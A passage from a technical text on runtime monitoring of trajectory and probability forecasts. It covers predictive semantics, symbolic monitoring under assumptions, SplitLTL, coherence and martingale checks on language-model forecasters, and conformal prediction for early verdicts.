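The three-valued rule covers every continuation, even one in which a car jumps 500 metres in a tenth of a second. A monitor that excludes such continuations can reach a definite verdict sooner. This method, called predictive semantics, is the subject of Zhang, Leucker and Dong's 2012 paper *Runtime Verification with Predictive Semantics*. In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker defines it by restricting the rule to the continuations that a given model allows. The verdict is true if φ holds on all of them and false if φ holds on none.

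The model should be an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. A definite verdict then holds whatever the system does next. If the model allows every sequence, the result is the ordinary three-valued rule. If the model is exact, the monitor must decide before the first observation whether all possible runs satisfy φ, which is model checking and requires as much computation. Leucker proposes choosing a model between these two extremes.

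For traffic, a simple model limits how fast a car can move. Let x be the car's position along its lane at time t, measured from where it was when the predictor issued the forecast. If the car never exceeds 20 metres per second and never reverses, its position at the due time T must lie between

x and x + 20 · (T − t).

The monitor compares this *reachable interval* with the positions that would make the forecast correct. If the two do not overlap, the monitor refutes the forecast. If the whole interval lies within those positions, the monitor confirms the forecast. If only part of it does, the verdict is inconclusive.

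| | Forecast of one position | Forecast of an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 3 s | 60 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Correct positions | 58 to 62 m, with the 2 m tolerance | 20 to 50 m |
| Latest reading | 25 m at 2 s | 30 m at 2.5 s |
| Reachable at 3 s | 25 to 45 m | 30 to 40 m |
| Early verdict | refuted | confirmed |

In the first case, the car has one second left and can cover at most 20 metres, so it cannot get beyond 45 metres. In the second, it has half a second left and cannot fall back below 30 metres or go beyond 40. Every position in that range agrees with the forecast.

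A monitor that reads the car's position ten times a second would have refuted the first forecast even earlier. The forecast of 60 metres requires the car to drive at top speed throughout, so the monitor can refute it once the car is more than 2 metres behind that pace. If the car drives at a steady 12.5 metres per second, which puts it at 25 metres after 2 seconds, the monitor refutes the forecast at 0.3 seconds. Even if the car starts at top speed and then stops at 25 metres, the monitor refutes the forecast by 1.4 seconds.

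A monitor can confirm a forecast early only once the reachable interval fits inside the range of correct positions, so precise forecasts take longer to confirm. The single-position forecast allows a range of 4 metres, which a car at top speed covers in 0.2 seconds, so it cannot be confirmed before 2.8 seconds. The forecast of 20 to 50 metres allows a range of 30 metres and can be confirmed as early as 1.5 seconds. A predictor can therefore get early confirmations by making vague forecasts, and a count of early verdicts would be a misleading measure of accuracy.

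A monitor can also report the fewest steps after which an event is possible and the most steps by which it must have occurred, as the one built by Kallwies and colleagues does. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and never drives faster than 15 metres per second, and the car ahead never reverses. Even if the car ahead stopped instantly, the gap would shrink by at most 1.5 metres per 0.1-second step. The gap cannot fall below 10 metres before step 14, and it may never do so, so the monitor outputs (14, ∞). A forecast that the gap will stay at least 10 metres for the next 1.3 seconds is therefore confirmed as soon as the predictor issues it.

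### What happens if the assumption is false

Both early verdicts in the table depend on the car obeying the limits until the due time. If the driver goes faster, the reasoning no longer supports either verdict, although either may still turn out to be right.

The driver would have to break the limits by different amounts to overturn each verdict. The car would have to average 33 metres per second over the last second for the refuted forecast to be correct. For the confirmed forecast to be wrong, it would have to average more than 40 metres per second forwards, or more than 20 backwards, over the last half second. A driver who speeds up to only 25 metres per second breaks the assumption without changing either verdict.

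The earliest verdicts have the least margin. At a steady 12.5 metres per second, the car has travelled 3.75 metres when the monitor refutes the first forecast at 0.3 seconds. The forecast would still come true if the car averaged only 20.1 metres per second from then on. By 2 seconds, the required average has risen to 33 metres per second. An engineer could have the monitor report the required average speed with each early verdict, so that a planner can distinguish a narrow refutation from a safe one.

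A more cautious assumption about the car's top speed is less likely to be wrong, but it delays the verdict. If the monitor assumes a top speed of 50 metres per second, the reachable interval in the first case runs from 25 to 75 metres, and the verdict at 2 seconds is inconclusive. If the car continues at 12.5 metres per second, the monitor refutes the forecast at 2.5 seconds, half a second before the outcome. Assuming the legal speed limit gives earlier verdicts than assuming a car's physical limit, but drivers exceed the legal limit far more often.

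An assumption about the driver is a claim about the future, so the monitor should check it too. With readings 0.1 seconds apart, a car that advances more than 2 metres between two readings, or moves backwards, has broken the assumption. The monitor has to allow for sensor noise before it reports a breach, because if each reading may be wrong by 0.5 metres, a parked car can seem to move by a metre in either direction.

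Predictive semantics gives no sensible answer after a breach, when the trace has left the model. The model then allows no continuation, so φ holds on every allowed continuation and also on none, and the conditions for "true" and "false" are both met. A program that tests for "true" first would confirm every open forecast. Kallwies and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a state for this case, in which the monitor outputs a marker for a broken assumption.

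Kallwies and colleagues supply the assumption separately, as a restriction on the possible traces, because writing it into the formula would rule out some verdicts. With the formula "if the driver always obeys the limits, the forecast is correct", the monitor could never refute the forecast, because the driver might still break the limits later. For the same reason, it could never confirm a forecast with the formula "the driver always obeys the limits, and the forecast is correct".

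The breach that overturns a verdict usually comes after the monitor has issued the verdict, when no marker can help. Under the plain three-valued rule, a monitor can discard a question once it has a definite verdict, but a forecast monitor that relies on assumptions should keep the forecast until its due time and then replace the early verdict with the observed outcome. This needs no extra memory in the running example, which already stores its forecasts for 30 steps.

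### Imprecise and missing readings

Position errors widen the reachable interval. If the reading of 25 metres may be wrong by half a metre, the interval becomes 24.5 to 45.5 metres, and the monitor still refutes the forecast of 60. A missing reading leaves the interval unchanged. If the car disappears behind a lorry at 2 seconds, the monitor has no reading at 2.5 seconds, but the limits it calculated for 3 seconds still apply.

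RLola's slack variables let an unknown sensor error cancel out, and the same idea works for missing readings. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, describe a monitor that adds up the last three readings of a processor's load and checks that the sum is at most 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. At the fourth step, the monitor adds 7 to the running sum and subtracts the missing reading, which has left the window.

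Interval arithmetic gives a range from 12 to 20 for the new sum, so the verdict is inconclusive. Symbolic monitoring represents the missing reading as a variable, *a*, and computes the sum as *a* + 9 + 7 − *a* = 16, which is a violation.

Kallwies and colleagues also include assumptions. Their monitor collects equations for the specification, the readings and the assumptions, then uses a solver to check which verdicts are compatible with them. If only "true" is compatible, the verdict is true. If neither "true" nor "false" is compatible, the readings contradict the assumptions, so the method detects a broken assumption without a special marker.

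In their tests on heartbeat recordings, the symbolic monitor gave precise results again after a period of missing input, while interval methods failed to recover from even a short gap. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a symbolic monitor can keep full precision in constant memory if its streams are all true-or-false values, or if they are all linear combinations of numbers. If a specification mixes the two, the memory needed can grow with the length of the trace. A forecast monitor mixes them whenever it compares a numerical residual with a tolerance, so on a long drive it may have to discard some information and return more inconclusive verdicts.

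Assumptions can also settle a forecast after its due time if nobody saw the outcome. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a car will be at 38 metres at 3 seconds, and any position from 36 to 40 metres counts as correct. The monitor detects the car at 30 metres at 2.5 seconds, then loses it behind a lorry. The car could be anywhere from 30 to 40 metres at 3 seconds, so the verdict is inconclusive. At 3.5 seconds, the car reappears at 35 metres. Since it cannot have reversed, it was no further than 35 metres at 3 seconds, and the monitor refutes the forecast.

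### What anticipation costs to compute

Checking one car in one lane takes only an addition and a comparison, but for general Lola specifications the monitor has to account for many interacting streams and all their possible futures. Hipler and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum in a four-room house. Being outside the charging room with less than 5 per cent battery is an error, and every move uses at least 3 per cent. If the robot is two rooms away from the charger with less than 8 per cent, its next move will leave it outside the charging room with less than 5 per cent. The monitor can therefore report the error before the battery drops below 5 per cent.

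The method does most of its computation before the robot starts. It works backwards from the end of the trace, computing how the values at one step limit those at the next, given everything that could follow. If two results in this backward calculation are the same, the results for all earlier steps repeat too, and the calculation can stop. During the run, the monitor combines the stored result with the latest readings.

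Hipler and colleagues point out that perfect anticipation, in which the monitor excludes every impossible value, is not computable in general. When no result repeats, their tool *widens* any numerical limit that keeps changing, by replacing it with infinity. The monitor remains *sound*, meaning that it never excludes a value that is still possible, but it may fail to settle a question that a perfect monitor would settle.

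Widening can still leave enough information to be useful. In one test, a program reduced x to zero in a loop, added 2 to y on each pass, and then required y to be at least 15. The monitor calculated that x had to be at least 8 before the loop, and if x was smaller, it reported the failure before the loop began. In another test, a simulated robot used the monitor to choose steering angles and avoided collisions even with errors of up to 30 per cent in its inputs.

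The monitor may be too slow for a car. In tests with a larger version of the vacuum-cleaning example, the slowest setting took an average of 384 milliseconds per step on a laptop, while the running example makes a forecast every 100 milliseconds. The tests used a prototype built on a general-purpose solver. The simple formula for the reachable interval avoids the problem for forecasts of position, but not for requirements that link several road users.

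### SplitLTL and predicted futures

The methods so far consider every future that remains possible. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (August 2026), Ulus instead checks each future that a predictor supplies against a requirement. The paper introduces Split Linear Temporal Logic (SplitLTL), in which a rule is a pair (φ_past, φ_future). The first formula uses only past operators and the second only future ones. The rule means "if φ_past holds now, then φ_future must hold from now on".

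For example, φ_past might be true when it has rained during the trip, and φ_future when the gap to the car ahead always stays at least 20 metres. The monitor evaluates the first formula on the observed history, which it updates with each reading, and the second on each predicted continuation. If it has not rained, the rule imposes no requirement and every continuation passes. After rain, the monitor rejects continuations in which the gap falls below 20 metres, and the planner chooses among the rest.

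The monitor reads each predicted continuation backwards, from its last state to the present. The reason is easiest to see with "until", which satisfies

(φ U ψ) at step t = ψ at t, or (φ at t and (φ U ψ) at t + 1).

The monitor can read a prediction backwards because the prediction, unlike the real future, is already complete when the monitor receives it. The value at t depends on the value at the next step, which the monitor would not yet have computed if it read forwards. Reading backwards, it already has that value and needs to remember only the one it computed most recently. "Until" then becomes its past counterpart, "since", so the same software can handle both halves of a rule.

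Ulus builds the framework on Reelay, a monitoring library that takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. Ulus notes that a planner may generate thousands of candidate futures with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 1,000 candidates of 300 states each would take 30 milliseconds. The paper reports no experiment with the complete framework, so its actual running time is unknown.

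A SplitLTL verdict is different from a verdict on the forecast, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose it has rained, and the gap is now 30 metres and changes steadily over the next 3 seconds. The forecast counts as correct if the gap at 3 seconds is within 2 metres of the predicted value.

| Predicted gap at 3 s | Actual gap at 3 s | SplitLTL verdict on the prediction | Forecast monitor's late verdict |
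|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 m | meets the requirement | confirmed |
| 30 m | 15 m | meets the requirement | refuted |
| 15 m | 15 m | violates the requirement | confirmed |
| 15 m | 30 m | violates the requirement | refuted |

All four combinations are possible, so neither verdict determines the other. The second row is the dangerous one because the planner accepts a predicted future that looks safe but does not happen. SplitLTL works as designed in that case. Ulus states that SplitLTL evaluates predictions to support decisions, unlike methods that derive early verdicts on whether a system is correct.

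The length of the prediction can also affect the result. "Always" covers only the states that the prediction contains, so a 3-second prediction passes even if the gap would become too small at 4 seconds. For predictions that are too short, Ulus recommends weak operators, which treat a missing state as satisfactory, so a prediction can pass just because it ended before the violation.

Filtering also reduces what a forecast monitor can check later. If each candidate future depends on a different action by the car, the car never takes the actions that lead to the rejected futures, so the monitor cannot check whether the predictor was wrong to expect danger in them.

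## Can forecasts be faulted without any outcome?

The early verdicts described so far depend on observations made after the issue time or on limits to how a car can move, but a monitor can also find faults by comparing forecasts with each other. If a predictor gives a car a 50 per cent chance of turning left and a 60 per cent chance of not turning left, at least one of these numbers is wrong, whatever the car does. Successive forecasts of the same event can reveal a fault too, because nobody should be able to predict how a good forecaster will revise its forecast.

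Both comparisons are better evidence about the forecaster than about any single forecast. The contradiction above does not show which of the two numbers is wrong, so the verdict on each forecast remains inconclusive until that forecast is due.

### Rules for related forecasts

A set of forecasts is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on questions about world events, using ten rules that coherent forecasts must follow. The table applies three of these rules to a car. F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives to statement P.

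| Rule | Requirement | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 for "turns left", 0.6 for "does not turn left" |
| Consequence, if P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 0.4 for "brakes to a halt", 0.3 for "brakes" |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.5 for "brakes", 0.8 for "halts if it brakes", 0.6 for "brakes and halts" |

Hardly any forecaster obeys such rules exactly, since the same model may answer 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of each violation with an *arbitrage metric*, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The trader replaces the forecasts F(x₁), …, F(xₙ) with new prices p₁, …, pₙ, and for each statement receives

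- ln pᵢ − ln F(xᵢ) if the statement is true,
- ln(1 − pᵢ) − ln(1 − F(xᵢ)) if it is false.

The trader chooses prices to maximize the lowest possible total. This maximum is the metric, and it is zero for coherent forecasts.

In the negation example, the trader sets a price of p for "turns left" and 1 − p for "does not turn left". The trader earns 2 ln p − ln(0.5 × 0.4) if the car turns left, and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(0.5 × 0.6) if it does not. When p is about 0.45, the trader earns about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but the metric for them is 0.057, because the logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

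### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most of these forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions, drawn from forecasting websites and news articles. The team compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

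| Check (arbitrage metric) | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional check has a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier scores, and only on the website questions, though the paper highlights correlations that high for some checks. Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

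*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting systems built on language models have become competitive with expert human forecasters but still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models that are now old, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model gave probabilities for 14 related statements about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate query. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee by betting at that model's probabilities.

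That profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. The ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports the 2024 finding with newer models and a different metric. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

Measured incoherence also depends on how the questions are asked. Most of the study's further experiments used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence rose significantly when the query included an irrelevant remark, such as one about the user's phone battery being at 70 per cent. The incoherence almost disappeared when the model received all 14 statements in one query. A monitor that tests coherence should therefore send each question separately, because a forecaster that receives them together can adjust its answers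 to make them consistent.

### Optimising a forecaster against its checks

The trader's prices are coherent forecasts, so they could replace the original ones. Paleka and colleagues built a program that does this. For each question, it generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts for all of them, and returns the trader's price for the original question. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the program reduced violations of the rules it targeted but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve the Brier score. The team tried only a few versions because of the cost.

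This result follows partly from arithmetic. Changing 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.61 to 0.605 if the car turns left, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it does not. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error whatever happens. However, the total falls by only 0.005 here. If the car turns left, the forecast for "turns left" gets worse, so a patch that returns only that forecast loses accuracy.

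Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasons behind each forecast. They trained a language model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for about seven related questions and to produce revised forecasts. They also tested simpler methods and versions with parts removed. In the table, "violations" are breaches of the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must sum to 1 if one of them has to happen.

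| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No training penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the penalty for incoherence did not reduce accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement. The forecasts in the last row passed the coherence check perfectly but were less accurate than the originals, so relying on such a check can be misleading.

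Training for coherence alone can make forecasts uninformative. A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent, for example, passes every negation check. Dragonevskiy trained language models against an adversary that searched for profitable bets, and half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term for calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often events happen, prevented the collapse.

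Training a forecaster for accuracy can also make its forecasts more coherent, though not on every rule. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced its arbitrage violations by 15 per cent overall on questions that Paleka and colleagues had written to resolve by 2028, but violations of the negation rule increased. An engineer who trains a forecaster on some of these rules should keep others out of training, because passing a rule used in training may show only that the training worked.

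### Revisions that nobody could predict

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.4 today and expects to give it 0.5 tomorrow, on average. It should then say 0.5 today, because it already has a reason to raise the forecast. If Q₁, Q₂, … are successive forecasts of the same event, a forecaster that makes full use of its earlier forecasts satisfies

E[Qᵢ₊₁ | Q₁, …, Qᵢ] = Qᵢ.

A sequence of forecasts is a *martingale* if the average next forecast equals the present one, whatever the earlier forecasts were. Its revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus used this property to assess repeated forecasts of a single number, and described how forecasters violate it by *smoothing*. A forecaster who dislikes large changes moves only part of the way towards what the new evidence supports, so the next revision tends to go in the same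 direction.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) extends the idea to forecasts that give a probability distribution, such as one over a car's possible positions. Its test draws a random position from each new forecast and finds that position's percentile in the previous forecast. If the sequence is calibrated, these percentiles are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. Only the final percentile, which compares the last forecast with what happened, needs the outcome. A monitor can leave that one out and test the rest, and if they fail, the forecasts cannot be calibrated, whatever the outcome.

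The new test can detect faults that Nordhaus's method misses. In Wilkinson and Ferro's example, a forecaster estimates the average correctly but believes that each future step has twice its true standard deviation. The revisions of the average show no fault, but the percentiles cluster too closely around the middle. The paper illustrates the test only with mathematical examples, not real forecasts.

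A steady trend in a forecast does not prove a fault. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that the martingale property restricts only the average revision. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening before a deadline, including a 1 per cent chance of happening tomorrow. If it doesn't happen tomorrow, the forecast should fall to about 9.1 per cent, and it will probably keep falling. The rare jump to 100 per cent balances the many small falls. A monitor that examined only the days without the event would wrongly report a fault.

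### How much should a forecast move?

Forecasts can also swing too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that when someone updates beliefs correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions, and the uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p).

If successive forecasts are 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7, each revision is 0.4 in size, so the movement (the sum of squared revisions) is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. The revisions of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected sum of squares equals the expected square of the total change from the first forecast to the outcome. If the first forecast is calibrated, this expected value is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The movement is already more than twice that, and the outcome will add one more revision, to 0 or 1.

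One such path is still weak evidence. From 0.3, the chance that a calibrated forecaster moves to 0.7 is at most 3/7, because a higher chance would raise the average next forecast above 0.3. The chance of falling from 0.7 to 0.3 has the same limit. The probability of all three swings is therefore at most (3/7)³, or about 8 per cent, so a calibrated predictor that makes thousands of forecasts could produce many such paths. But if an engineer picks five unrelated events in advance, the probability that all five show this path is at most about 3 in a million.

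### The Martingale Score for language models

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) looked for predictable revisions in a language model's reasoning. A second model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step supported a given answer. The Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict each change in the rating from the rating before it. A positive score means high ratings tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more convinced of its initial view.

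The team tested six models with three kinds of instruction on forecasting questions, debates about personal values, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average for forecasting was 0.037 per step, which means that a question rated 0.8 gains about 0.02 more at the next step than one rated 0.2. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

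A positive score may mean that the initial view was too cautious or that the reasoning added confidence without good grounds. On forecasting questions, larger scores went with worse Brier scores, which favours the second explanation. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show this link for the decisions on papers.

That study gave the models no new evidence between steps. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) added a news item and compared each model's revision with that of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The models often revised their forecasts in the right direction but by far too little, much like a forecaster that smooths. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest current systems.

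### Trajectory forecasts reissued at every step

A trajectory predictor usually gives its candidate paths probabilities that sum to 1 by design, so a single forecast cannot break the negation rule. However, forecasts for different road users can contradict each other. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, notes that many predictors treat each road user separately and so lack consistency across the scene. For example, a predictor might give car A a 70 per cent chance of entering a junction first and car B a 60 per cent chance. Only one car can be first, so these probabilities should not sum to more than 100 per cent, but they sum to 130. The monitor can report this fault as soon as the predictor issues the forecasts.

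The running example also provides many revisions. The predictor issues a path of 30 points every tenth of a second, so forecasts F0 to F29 all include a position for the moment 3.0 seconds. The last point of F0 and the second-to-last point of F1 both refer to that moment. The monitor has to compare these two points to measure a revision, since the last points of F0 and F1 refer to different times.

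In the earlier example, the front car drives at 15 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the predictor assumes at every step that the car will hold its current speed. The table gives positions relative to where the car was at 0.0 seconds.

| Time of forecast (s) | Forecast position at 3.0 s (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 45.00 |
| 0.1 | 44.41 |
| 0.2 | 43.84 |
| 0.5 | 42.25 |
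| 1.0 | 40.00 |
| 2.0 | 37.00 |
| Observed at 3.0 | 36.00 |

Every revision lowers the forecast. After half a second, the newest forecast is 2.75 metres below the first, exceeding the 2-metre tolerance 2.5 seconds before the late verdict on F0. But Lewis's warning applies here too. A calibrated predictor might lower its forecast slightly at each step while the driver keeps braking, and raise it sharply in the rare cases when the driver stops braking. To show that the predictor reacts too slowly, an engineer needs revisions from many braking cars, including those that stop braking early.

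The martingale property also applies only to probabilities and averages, but the running example uses the endpoint of the highest-ranked path. Suppose the probability of going straight falls from 51 to 49 per cent and the probability of turning left rises from 49 to 51. The highest-ranked endpoint may jump many metres, although the forecast has barely changed. A monitor should therefore test the probability of each manoeuvre, or the average position across all paths, weighted by probability.

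*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a simpler rule for pairs of road users. Each forecast gives probabilities for labels that describe how the two will pass each other, and the most likely label may change only once. If the probability of one label goes from 0.45 to 0.55 and back, the forecast fails this rule, although the squared changes add up to only 0.02. The rule may help a planner that follows the most likely label, but a failure is poor evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

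Some developers train predictors to make successive forecasts agree. *Bootstrap Motion Forecasting With Self-Consistent Constraints* (2022) matches each predicted path with the closest path predicted one step later and requires their overlapping parts to be consistent. This can remove pointless jumps between forecasts, but too strong a constraint could produce the smoothing that Nordhaus described. It is also uncertain how much consistency helps driving. *Mode Collapse Happens* cites earlier simulations in which consistency over time was important for the planner, but *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that it correlated only weakly with driving performance for both planners tested.

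### Coherent but wrong

A forecaster can pass both tests and still always be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. This person's forecasts never contradict each other, and if they never change, they have no predictable revisions either.

Wilkinson and Ferro describe a similar problem with their own test. If the test compares a calibrated sequence of forecasts for one quantity with the outcome of an unrelated quantity, only the final percentile changes. The earlier percentiles still look perfect, so the sequence will probably pass the full test. In traffic, a predictor that places every car 3 metres too far ahead can give coherent forecasts with unpredictable revisions, but every forecast will miss the 2-metre tolerance at its due time.

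## What probability can an early verdict carry?

Past residuals can reveal errors that coherence tests miss. Conformal prediction turns these residuals into a margin of error with a stated probability. A monitor can then give an early verdict such as "confirmed, with a probability of at least 95 per cent". The method works with any predictor and needs no model of how cars move, but it requires the new forecast to be made under the same conditions as the old ones.

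### From past residuals to a region

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 99 drives and takes one forecast from each, along with its observed outcome. These are the calibration runs. The engineer then

1. calculates a score for each run, which here is the residual in metres;
2. sorts the 99 scores and picks the 95th smallest, say 4.6 metres;
3. draws a circle with a radius of 4.6 metres around each new forecast position.

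The other car will be inside the circle at the due time with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided that the new run and the 99 old ones come from the same conditions. The new residual, still unknown, is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 residuals. It therefore has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed 4.6 metres. Formally, the runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

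For K calibration runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the radius is the p-th smallest score, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If p is larger than K, no finite radius provides the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues' survey of the method gives the minimum number of runs as (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 for a 95 per cent guarantee and 99 for a 99 per cent one.

The 99 forecasts must come from more than one drive. In the running example, the predictor issues F0 to F98 within ten seconds, so their residuals mostly reflect what one driver did in that time. If that driver kept a steady speed, all 99 residuals would be small and would reveal little about the next driver.

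A circle of 4.6 metres is too wide to confirm a forecast with a 2-metre tolerance. The engineer can instead count how many calibration scores are within the tolerance. If 70 of the 99 are, the monitor can give each new forecast a probability of about 70 per cent of being within it. But every forecast gets the same probability, whether the other car is on an empty motorway or approaching a junction, so the planner cannot use it to identify the more reliable forecasts. The probability is more useful when the forecast has to support a particular claim, such as that a gap will stay wide enough.

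### Two algorithms for temporal requirements

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to requirements in signal temporal logic (STL). Its direct algorithm calibrates the robustness margin, which measures how far a requirement is from failing.

A requirement might be that the gap to the car ahead stays at least 10 metres for the next 3 seconds. If the smallest gap on the predicted path is 16 metres, the predicted margin is 6 metres. For each calibration run, the engineer subtracts the actual margin from the predicted one, so a positive score means that the predictor overestimated the margin. If the 95th smallest of the 99 scores is 4 metres, the monitor confirms the requirement early, because the predicted margin is larger. If the smallest predicted gap were 13 metres, the margin would be only 3 metres and the verdict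 would be inconclusive. An early refutation needs a second calibration with the subtraction reversed.

The indirect algorithm calibrates the predicted states. It calculates a separate radius for each future step, then evaluates the requirement for the worst position inside each circle. Suppose the predicted gap is 14 metres at 2.0 seconds, with a radius of 3 metres, and 12.5 metres at 2.8 seconds, with a radius of 4 metres. The gap could then fall to 11 metres at the earlier time and 8.5 metres at the later one. The verdict is inconclusive, but the monitor can report that the possible violation is at 2.8 seconds, which the direct algorithm cannot do.

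This detail requires much more data. All 30 circles must hold at once with 95 per cent probability, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability by 30, leaving 1/600 for each step. That takes at least 599 calibration runs instead of 19. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this increase. Its method divides the residual at each step by the largest one seen at that step in separate data, and scores each run by its largest ratio. A single quantile then covers all the steps, so 19 calibration runs are again enough.

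### The aircraft and driving experiments

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tested their algorithms in two simulators, with a recurrent neural network as the predictor and a target of 95 per cent. In the first, an F-16 fighter performed a ground-avoidance manoeuvre and had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. In the second, a car drove through a long left turn under one of two lane-keeping controllers. One requirement was that it stay near the centre of the lane, and another was that it return there quickly after drifting away. The F-16 test used 5,680 calibration runs, and each car test used 200.

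| Direct algorithm, 100 test runs each | Error within the calibrated limit | No wrong confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Car, imitation-trained controller, stay near centre | 95 | 99 |
| Car, controller with a learned safety function, stay near centre | 95 | 100 |
| Car, imitation-trained controller, return to centre | 98 | 99 |
| Car, controller with a learned safety function, return to centre | 92 | 98 |

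The middle column tests the guarantee. Its lowest value, 92, is within the range expected by chance with 200 calibration runs and 100 tests. The last column is weaker evidence because a run with no confirmation also counts as a success, so a monitor that never confirmed anything would score 100.

The indirect algorithm also gave no wrong confirmations for the F-16, but its estimates were more cautious. With 200 steps to cover, the formula selects the largest of the 5,680 scores at each step, so the worst calibration run sets that step's radius. The team had too few runs to try this algorithm on the car.

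Both experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The predictor forecast the motion of the monitored vehicle itself, and the calibration and test runs came from the same simulator with the same settings. Other road users are harder to forecast, and nobody can hold their behaviour constant between calibration and use.

### Neural predictive monitoring

Another line of work starts from a model of the system. Model checkers can often determine from it whether the current state could lead to a violation, but they are usually too slow to run during operation. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) review their solution, neural predictive monitoring, in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. The model checker labels many example states in advance, and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. Conformal prediction then limits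 the network's error and identifies answers that the monitor should reject as unreliable.

For a yes-or-no question, the calibrated output is a set of answers. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) requires this set to contain the true answer with at least the chosen probability, even if the monitor has only noisy past observations. A set with one answer is a definite verdict, and a set with both is inconclusive. A newer version, GenQPM, uses generative models to handle systems with random behaviour. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) reports that these models also help explain possible failures.

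A network trained to imitate a model checker learns one requirement, so a new requirement means new labels and retraining. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues instead use a general trajectory predictor, which needs only recalibration. Their approach also suits a forecast monitor better because it computes scores from forecasts and their outcomes, whereas the network predicts a verdict on the system without using the system's own forecasts.

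### What the 95 per cent refers to

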